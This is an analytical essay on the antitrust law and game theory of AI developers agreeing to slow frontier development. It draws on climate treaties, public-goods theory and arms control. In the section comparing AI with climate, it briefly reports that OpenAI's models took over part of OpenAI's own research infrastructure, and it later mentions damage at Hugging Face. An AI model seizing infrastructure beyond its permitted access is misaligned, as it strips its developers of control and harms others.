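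An agreement to slow technical progress can count as a restraint of trade even if it doesn't fix prices. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled without a trial. The case is also a reason not to be too lenient toward such agreements, since the technology the carmakers allegedly held back protected the public.

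### Safety as a justification

Companies can't defend a restraint of trade by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and make buildings less safe. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception. In 1986 the Court rejected a similar argument from dentists in Indiana, who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers and said they were protecting patients.

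The case for pacing resembles the engineers' argument, since its supporters say competitive pressure makes AI development unsafe. Developers would have a stronger case if they could show that a safety rule gave customers a better product, such as a model that fails less often. But preventing a catastrophe mostly benefits the public as a whole, not customers in particular.

One of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) doubted that courts or agencies should offset harm to competition with other kinds of benefits, and thought the 1978 ruling arguably forbids it. If it does, the law gives the least weight to the part of safety that is a public good, which rivals are most tempted to leave to each other.

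Antitrust law may leave some room for agreements between rivals that serve a social purpose. In 1993 an appeals court said a trial judge should have weighed the social benefits of a financial aid agreement between MIT and other universities. The universities said the agreement helped poorer students attend. But universities are charities, and a court may be less willing to weigh such benefits for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

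Investors have faced the same problem over climate change. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the firms had used their shareholdings in coal companies to reduce coal production, partly through climate alliances. A federal judge let most of the case proceed in August 2025.

### When public statements become an agreement

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company can slow down alone for any reason. Several companies can also slow down at the same time if each decides independently. The Supreme Court held in 1954 that parallel behaviour does not by itself prove an agreement, and in 2007 that a plaintiff must allege facts that make an agreement plausible.

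But companies can agree without signing anything or even meeting. In a 1939 case, a Texas cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients. The chain asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on rival cinemas, and they largely complied. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without direct evidence that the distributors had talked to one another. Each knew that the others had received the same proposal and that the plan required them to act together.

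A company can face antitrust enforcement for a public offer to a rival even if the rival never accepts it. In 2004 the chief executive of Valassis, which published newspaper coupon inserts, told investors on a conference call that the company would stop fighting for market share if its only rival did the same, and would otherwise go back to cutting prices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) called this an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. The FTC relied on the FTC Act, which covers invitations even when they aren't accepted. Customers can't sue under that act, so to win a lawsuit they would have to prove that the rival accepted.

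A company that publicly promises to act if its rivals do comes close enough to what Valassis said to raise legal concerns. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals is less legally exposed because it concerns reducing risk, names no company and describes to the public how Anthropic makes decisions. An offer to delay a particular run for three months if two named rivals did the same would be much easier to read as an invitation to collude. Although vague pledges are legally safer, they change less, because names, dates and an observable trigger are also what make an offer useful to a rival.

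Sending the offers through a neutral evaluator would not remove the antitrust risk. Courts can treat a go-between who coordinates rivals as part of the conspiracy. An appeals court did so in 2015 with Apple, which had helped publishers raise e-book prices.

### The European rule

The EU treaties ban companies from making agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the cartel.

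An exception covers agreements that improve products or promote progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave substantial competition in place. The Commission used this exception in 1999 to let manufacturers agree to stop making and importing the least efficient washing machines, a fairly close precedent for an agreement not to sell unsafe AI models.

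Companies can no longer apply for that kind of clearance, because the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004 (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). It has since created only one safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors, an informal one for sustainability. Developers would have to judge for themselves whether a pact met all four conditions, and a slowdown that included every leading developer might well fail the fourth.

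### The request for an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government to mediate talks between developers or "at least enable" them by granting a "narrow waiver" for some discussions of safety, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. This is a larger request because a slowdown restrains every company that joins, while companies can discuss how to test models without restraining anyone.

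The replies were hostile. On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for both regulations and an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Ferguson thought the companies wanted barriers to protect them from new competitors. The administration made the same accusation with the phrase "moat-digging".

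An antitrust exemption from Congress also looked unlikely. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies, Huamani reports. President Trump had rejected the calls for regulation, so the companies could not count on the government to impose a slowdown instead.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in northern California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the four companies broke Section 1 by agreeing to improve their products more slowly, which reduces the value of a subscription. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, and they are asking for a jury trial, triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

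The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses and describe the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They present Altman's remark that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption as evidence of intent, and Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the law might forbid what they were doing. If a court accepts that reading of the request, other companies will have a good reason not to ask for permission.

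The plaintiffs object that the companies agreed privately to slow down instead of going through the government. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

The alleged agreement has very little content. Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier, but he promised to let in evaluators, which would not slow any company down. Musk replied, "Dario is right". Agreeing with an essay is different from promising to act on it, and none of these statements set a speed or a date. The plaintiffs would also have to show how much better the models would have been without the agreement.

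A remark by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, may help the plaintiffs more. Stan reports that Lehane confirmed OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. If the case goes forward, the plaintiffs can demand records of those discussions, though the discussions may have been only about testing.

*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the case was at an early stage on 3 October, when the court had not certified a class. Even a weak suit can discourage cooperation, because a company that loses pays triple damages. Suppose that contributing in the five-player example slows progress and so harms each contributor's customers by 0.5. Each member of a pact that loses in court then pays 1.5. The table shows the chance of losing that would cancel a member's gain from the pact.

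| Members of the pact | Gain per member | With triple damages | With single damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 13% | 40% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 40% | Never |
| 5 | 1.0 | 67% | Never |

Legal risk most easily deters the pact of three, which would otherwise be stable, because its members gain so little. These figures may understate the risk to a company, since American courts can make one member of an illegal agreement pay the damages for all of them. A player that contributes alone faces no antitrust risk but loses 0.6.

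### Four routes to lawful cooperation

Courts usually weigh the effects of safety standards instead of condemning them outright, but they also look at who wrote them. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled against a maker of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, because it had packed a standards meeting with people recruited to vote against plastic conduit. The same year, an appeals court cleared the American Petroleum Institute, which had been slow to certify a company's oil-well rods. Buyers had remained free to use uncertified rods. An AI standard would therefore be legally safest if independent experts wrote it and developers could decline to follow it. But developers could then free-ride, unless customers, insurers or governments insisted on the standard.

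Before carrying out a plan, companies can describe it to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. In 2020 the department promised answers within a week for projects responding to the pandemic, so it can move quickly when it wants to. A favourable letter states only the department's present intentions and would not prevent a private lawsuit like the one in California.

Only Congress can protect companies from both prosecution and private suits, by passing a statutory exemption. An official's approval is not enough. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that said the government had known about and encouraged their scheme. The White House Accord therefore gives its signatories no immunity, although a promise to hire auditors carries little antitrust risk.

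The Defense Production Act might already offer AI companies a legal way to agree on a slowdown. It lets the president authorise voluntary agreements between companies to meet a threat to national defence, and companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust suits. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Using it for AI would require an administration that wanted a slowdown.

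If a law limits the speed of development, companies can comply without making an agreement with each other. They can also lobby for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, even when the lobbyists hope to harm their competitors. The July statement "Pacing the Frontier" asked for government support, so it was mostly protected, although the plaintiffs cite it as an early sign of coordination.

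### Whether an exemption is justified

Most of the experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in November thought existing law could handle safety cooperation, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have a long history of using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Others expected that an exemption from Congress would be badly written or soon made obsolete by technology, and thought guidance would be easier to correct. Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

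They are probably right about tests, audits and incident reports. But an agreement on speed may be the most valuable kind. In Gan's simulations, extra safety work achieved far more when the laboratories also followed a common rule on how fast to go. Existing law is harshest on agreements about speed, and guidance can't bind a private plaintiff. An exemption would also let companies write a contract that a court could enforce, whereas courts won't enforce an illegal cartel. In the five-player example, a contractual penalty of more than 0.6 for anyone who stopped contributing would keep all five in the agreement.

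Critics reply that the companies mainly want protection from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". A leader that persuades its rivals to slow down keeps its lead and saves money on research, whether or not the danger is real.

The charge that companies use safety agreements to protect themselves from competition is strongest when they ask for a broad antitrust exemption and for regulations that newcomers would struggle to meet. It is weaker against a pact that binds only the leaders, because smaller companies could then catch up. An exemption could be limited to training runs above a stated size, expire after a year or two, require a government official to attend the companies' meetings, and exclude any discussion of prices or customers. A company that wanted protection from competition would gain much less from such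 an exemption, so its reaction to these limits would be some evidence of its motives.

### Which pledges each route would permit

| Route | Pledges it would probably permit | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| None needed | A company's own pauses, if-then commitments and unconditional promises, such as admitting evaluators | Any exchange of promises to slow down |
| Independent standards body | Common tests, audits and incident reports that developers may decline | Shared limits on speed or capability |
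| Justice Department review | The same, and perhaps a brief joint pause in one dangerous line of work | Protection from private suits |
| Statutory exemption | Conditional pledges to delay, threshold commitments and shared limits on perplexity, on terms set by Congress | Protection from European law |
| Government rules | Any of these measures, as a legal duty | Developers beyond the government's reach |

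In November, OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to superintelligence. Making those limits binding would require an antitrust exemption or a law, as would most versions of coordinated pausing, in which developers must stop related work if another developer's model fails a test.

Clubs run by companies carry a separate legal risk, because rivals that jointly deny outsiders something they need to compete may be organising an illegal boycott. In 1945 the US Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a news agency owned by newspapers, for letting its members block local competitors from joining. A club of AI developers that shared safety information or insurance would face less of this risk if it admitted any company that passed a published test.

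## Where the incentives differ from climate

A legal pact can still fail if its terms don't suit its members' incentives. Diplomats designed most remedies for free-riding with emissions or trade in mind. Frontier AI differs from climate in several ways, some that help cooperation and some that hurt it.

| Feature | Climate | Frontier AI | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties that matter | Dozens of large emitters | Five to ten companies and two leading states | Easier |
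| Harm that falls on whoever causes it | A tiny share, decades later | Sometimes a large share, quickly | Easier |
| Prize for being ahead | Somewhat cheaper goods | Large profits and perhaps military power | Harder |
| Speed | Decades, and a country can make up for a missed cut | Months, and some lapses may be permanent | Harder |
| Agreement on the danger | Broad | Weak, even among experts | Harder |
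| First movers | Governments | Companies | Easier to start, harder to enforce |
| How efforts add up | Every tonne counts the same | Depends on the kind of safety work | Mixed |

### Fewer parties with more to lose

The United States and China emit about 40 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases, but they had about 90 per cent of the computing power in the sample of large AI machines that Pilz and colleagues studied. The supply chain for AI chips is also narrow, with at most three manufacturers worldwide for many steps. By comparison, Belfield notes that each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which limits trade in nuclear technology, has between 6 and 59.

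A threat to stop cooperating is more believable when few countries are involved. Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) uses the Great Lakes, which the United States and Canada share, as an example. If one country went back to polluting the lakes, the other would have little reason to keep cleaning them, so each can believe the other's threat to stop. The threat is weaker with more countries. For example, others went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol after the United States rejected it.

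An AI developer also bears a larger share of the harm it causes than an emitter does. Almost all the damage from a country's emissions falls on other countries and later generations, whereas OpenAI's models took over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. But since a company can't lose more than it is worth, most of the loss from a very large disaster would still fall on others.

### The prize for being ahead

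A country that skips its emissions cuts may sell slightly cheaper steel, but it doesn't gain power over countries that make their cuts. A lead in AI could bring both wealth and power. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites estimates that AI could be worth up to $17 trillion to $26 trillion a year worldwide. Voters also have money at stake. Axios reports that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market is tied to hopes for AI, and that a record third of American wealth depends on the same shares.

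The military prize is harder to judge. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that a superintelligent system could find an enemy's missile submarines or build a perfect missile defence, leaving a nuclear power unable to retaliate. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures would defeat such efforts, and others who expect spies to erase any lead. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years. But governments act on what they expect, so the prospect of a military advantage can start a race even if the advantage turns out to be temporary.

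Political scientists say that a state cares about relative gains when it cares how well it does compared with a rival, not only how well it does in absolute terms. If two states cared only about relative gains, they would have nothing to bargain over, because any agreement that helped one would hurt the other. A danger to both states gives them something to bargain over.

In the five-player example, suppose a player who refuses to contribute gains 0.5 by overtaking rivals who hold back and loses 0.3 through accidents caused by its own unsafe conduct. The last column applies if there is no penalty and the only deterrent is the threat that the other four will stop contributing too.

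| | Refuser gets if the other four contribute | Penalty needed | Chance of all four stopping needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.6 | Above 0.6 | Above 37.5% |
| With the gain from overtaking | 2.1 | Above 1.1 | Above 52% |
| With the gain and the private loss | 1.8 | Above 0.8 | Above 38% |

In the tariff example, four members could together take 1.0 from an outsider. That is too little to deter a player who would gain 0.5 by overtaking, but enough if the player also expects the private loss. The threat to stop contributing is a more reliable deterrent than a fixed penalty, because a player cannot overtake rivals who have stopped holding back, but it works only if the others notice the defection in time.

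Small coalitions suffer most if the overtaker takes its gain from its careful rivals. Leaving aside the private loss, if two outsiders each took 0.5 from a coalition of three, its members' payoffs would fall from 0.2 to about −0.13, and they would stop cooperating. Four members facing one overtaker would still get about 0.48 each, and none would leave, because the coalition would then collapse. The smallest group that can cooperate therefore grows from three to four.

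### Speed, and disagreement about the danger

The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that fishing and climate disputes become easier to resolve over time. Countries meet repeatedly, the damage becomes visible, and the reward for free-riding shrinks, as when overfishing leaves no fish to catch. But in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the first to succeed might keep its lead permanently, and a rival's dangerous shortcuts may stay hidden until it is too late.

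That view is too gloomy about the race so far, because developers have released one model after another, and the damage at Hugging Face was visible enough to make OpenAI pause. Abraham and colleagues take a middle position. In their model, two countries choose their pace in every round, but AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. The threat of punishment then deters less, because there may be no later round in which to impose it.

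In the five-player example, when players take four rounds to notice cheating, they cooperate only if each values a round at least 0.78 times as much as the one before. If there is a 25 per cent chance in each round that someone wins the race and ends the game, even perfectly patient players value the next round only 0.75 times as much as the current one, so cooperation fails.

Governments have accepted the basic science of climate change for decades, though their negotiators still argue about who should pay. AI researchers don't agree on how large the danger is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 2,700 of them, in which between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The rest put the chance lower. As in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, players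 who don't know where the danger begins have less reason to hold back.

Roussel and colleagues think concern about AI safety is growing, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments began opening in 2023. But public concern has not determined leaders' positions. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's view in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

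### Companies as first movers

In climate diplomacy, governments made the promises and then imposed rules on their companies, whereas in AI the companies promised first. A few chief executives can agree much faster than 200 governments. Altman, for example, matched Amodei's offer on outside evaluators within days.

A company can't make promises on behalf of its government. If officials fear that a foreign rival is catching up, they can press a cautious company to go faster or pay a less cautious one to do the work. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race leads governments to relax their rules at home and commit to little abroad, while all of them profess support for responsible AI. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president also has to compete for votes every four years, and a policy that wins votes may hurt the country in its competition with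 China, or the reverse.

### How individual efforts add up

The benefit of emissions cuts depends on their total, so a tonne saved in India does as much good as a tonne saved in Canada, and a country that cuts nothing doesn't undo the others' cuts. Economists call this a total-effort good. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) pointed out that many public goods work differently. How much everyone gets of a weakest-link good depends on the smallest contribution, as when each family maintains a stretch of the same sea wall, while for a best-effort good only the largest contribution counts.

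| Kind of good | Example outside AI | Part of AI safety | Remedy that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Cutting emissions | Reducing the number of accidents | Penalties, members-only benefits and conditional pledges |
| Weakest link | Eradicating smallpox | Slowing the frontier | Participation thresholds, inspections and help for those who can't comply |
| Best effort | Inventing the polio vaccine | Discovering safety methods | Joint funding and free publication |

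Hirshleifer found that people free-ride less on weakest-link goods than on total-effort goods, and more on best-effort ones. To see why, suppose each of the five players still gives up 1 by contributing, but gains 2 only if all five contribute. If the other four contribute, a player who refuses now gets 0 instead of 1, so no penalty is necessary. But if one player is sure to refuse, the other four would each lose 1 by contributing, so they stop too. Anthropic used much the same reasoning when it declined to pause alone.

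Now suppose that one safety discovery costs 1 and gives every player 0.4, and that making it again adds nothing. No player would pay for it alone, but if all five split the cost, each pays 0.2 and gains 0.2 overall. A player who gained more than 1 from the discovery would pay for it alone, which is roughly how the world got polio vaccines. Americans developed them for American children, and other countries then used them. When no single country gains enough, several can pay together, as European governments do for the particle physics laboratory CERN.

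A club that keeps secrets therefore does the most harm in safety research, which is also where rivals can most easily help each other. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that even competitors benefit from working together on certain research, including ways of verifying agreements and evaluating risks. Cooperation is harder on safety methods that also make models more capable.

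Slowing the frontier is closer to a weakest-link good, because the fastest developer determines where the frontier is. Preventing accidents is harder to classify. If five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 41 per cent. That falls to 35 per cent if one developer cuts its risk to 1 per cent, to 14 per cent if four do, and to 5 per cent if all five do. Each developer's precautions reduce the total risk, much as each tonne of carbon avoided reduces warming. But if the fifth developer's risk is 60 per cent, the same precautions by the other four lower the total only from 74 to 62 per cent.

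Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, call such in-between cases weaker-link goods. The least careful party matters most, but the others' efforts still help. A developer that treats safety as a pure weakest-link good will give up too easily when it sees a careless rival.

A discovery also protects people only if developers use it. Smallpox eradication had the same two stages. One good vaccine was enough for the world, but every country had to stop the disease spreading. Barrett's chapter puts the international aid for the campaign at about $100 million and the benefit at $1.35 billion a year. Even so, the campaign nearly failed for lack of money. Poor countries needed help to stop the spread, and rich ones gave little beyond what the World Health Organization required.

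Money can solve that kind of problem when the weakest party is willing but poor. It would help a small developer that can't afford to protect its models from theft, but would do much less with a rich developer that thinks the precautions are unnecessary. A careless AI developer may also make a very large profit, whereas no country profited from having smallpox.

### Prisoner's dilemma, assurance game or neither

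People who see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma emphasise how much the winner stands to gain. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a one-off contest between the United States and China. In the model, cooperation brings the fastest economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other. The rivalry gets worse when the model includes powerful new weapons, repeated play or the chance to strike first. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that trust can't stop a winner-takes-all race and that states must change the game.

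Others think fear is the main obstacle. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that racing to superintelligence is so dangerous that each state should prefer to hold back if the other does, which makes the race an assurance game. Boris Babic and Brian Wong compare AI competition to a stag hunt in *Fortune* (2026) and warn that mistrust could lead each side to overestimate the threat from the other. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, considers lack of trust the core problem and fears that one government could mistake the other's AI failure for a deliberate act.

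Abraham and colleagues' simpler, one-off model gives an exact condition for deciding between the two. Suppose the first country to build AGI gets 10 and the second gets 4, and a careful country has a one-in-five chance of beating a racer. Two careful countries can expect 7 each. If one of them races instead, its expected payoff rises by 1.8, but racing by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by c because of the added danger. If c is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, each country prefers to be careful as long as the other is.

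In this model, one racer creates all the danger, so a country can't make itself safer by holding back alone, and mutual racing is always a possible outcome. Roussel and colleagues drop that assumption. Their two states either race, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the racer wins, or pause to take full precautions. A state that pauses can still win, but if the two are evenly matched, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 68 per cent. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely 0. The table uses their formulas for a winner-takes-all race with moderate uncertainty about the technology.

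| How bad a catastrophe is, compared with how good winning is | Equal rivals | One state is 80% likely to win if both behave alike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 times | Both race | Both race |
| 0.5 times | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 1 times | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 2 times | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 3 times | Both pause | Both pause |

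So the same race can be either game, depending on how bad the players think a catastrophe would be. When one rival is ahead, it can be neither. The leader has enough of a lead to be careful, but the laggard sees the leader's caution as its only chance to win. Trust doesn't help in that case, because the leader already knows the laggard will keep racing.

Both camps also tend to assume that each government would prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race. A leader who thinks the danger is small and the lead is valuable wants the race to continue, which game theorists call deadlock. Trump's remarks fit deadlock better than either game, while Hassabis and Amodei have talked as if they were in an assurance game. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, much of the American argument for racing rests on a mistake, though China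 could start racing in response.

An assurance game breaks down if even one player would defect while its rival cooperated, because the rival is then right to fear defection and reassurance can't help. The reluctant player would need a reason to cooperate, such as better evidence of the danger or relief from chip controls.

A government's attitude to inspections may be better evidence of whether it plans to cheat than its speeches are. In either game, both states gain from a limit that binds them both, but only a state that plans to cheat gains from weak inspections. This test is imperfect, because an honest government may also refuse inspectors to protect military secrets.

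### One club, two clubs or none

An AI club that included both the United States and China would have difficulty using rewards or penalties. The best reward it could offer is advanced chips, which the United States withholds from China to stay ahead. Penalties would be no easier, because either country could retaliate on a scale that few members could bear. Each country would also suspect that the other had joined to slow it down.

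Rivalry could instead produce two clubs. Belfield has proposed a US-led partnership in which allied governments and companies would develop frontier AI together, leaving agreements with adversaries to its final phase. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later President Xi Jinping called for a global system of AI governance. As China makes more of its own chips, it will have more to offer members of a club it leads.

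Barrett describes a similar pattern in technical standards. Some countries prefer a separate standard, even if it is no better, because it gives their producers a smaller market with less competition. He uses this to explain why Europe and North America had different television systems. With AI, a weak safety standard in one club could harm members of another club as well as its own, a danger that incompatible televisions didn't pose.

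Two clubs could in theory do as well as one. Suppose three of the five players form one club and two form another, and each club gives its members a benefit of 0.7 on condition that they contribute. All five contribute and get 1.7 each, as in a single club. But if the smaller club drops its condition and its members stop contributing, they get 1.9 each and the other club's members get only 0.9. A member of the strict club who switched to the lax one and stopped contributing would get 1.5, so the strict club would start to lose members or lower its standard.

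The Cold War suggests a way to limit that. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union, which each led a bloc of allies, submitted identical drafts of what became the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Neither gave up its own weapons, but both wanted fewer countries to have them. American and Chinese AI clubs could likewise agree on minimum rules for their members, such as protecting dangerous models from theft, long before the two powers agreed to slow each other down. Root also finds that the danger of misuse and proliferation could create the conditions for such cooperation. Rivalry therefore need not rule out clubs, though it probably does rule out one that shares its best technology with both powers.

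### Where arms control fits better

Arms control has to deal with two dominant rivals, hidden conduct and a fear of falling behind, which climate treaties mostly avoid. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each sent inspectors to watch the other. The Soviet Union accepted the larger cut because both sides ended with zero.

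Negotiators of an AI agreement would face the same choice between equal cuts and equal results. If the United States and China both paused for a year, the leader would keep its lead, whereas a shared ceiling on capability would let the other country catch up. The United States would probably prefer the pause and China the ceiling, even if they agreed completely about the danger.

Abraham and colleagues cite nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as cases in which a shared danger led adversaries to accept restraint. The convention gives little reason for trust, though. It opened for signature in 1972 with no provision for inspections, and the Soviet Union went on to run an enormous secret weapons programme. AI software is as easy to hide as germs, although the data centres that train the largest models are harder to conceal. Rendall and colleagues add that governments can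 count missiles but have only rough measures of AI capability, so each side may believe it is ahead.

Nuclear rivals also had a reason for patience that AI rivals may lack. Each could survive a first strike and hit back, so neither gained by rushing. *Why AGI is not like climate change* argues that a country beaten to superintelligence could not hit back. But if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrents would survive, losing the AI race would not be fatal, and governments could take more care.

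Having only two parties also makes an agreement fragile. When the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating, the treaty ended, whereas the Paris Agreement survived an American withdrawal. The superpowers also took until 1972, almost 23 years after the first Soviet nuclear test, to agree on the first limits on their long-range nuclear weapons, and AI negotiators are unlikely to have that long.

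A frightening event can speed up agreement between rivals. According to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), President Kennedy put the odds of disaster in the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 at between one in three and even. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline the following June and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in August. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to create in September 2026 resembles the hotline, but they have not agreed on anything like the test ban.
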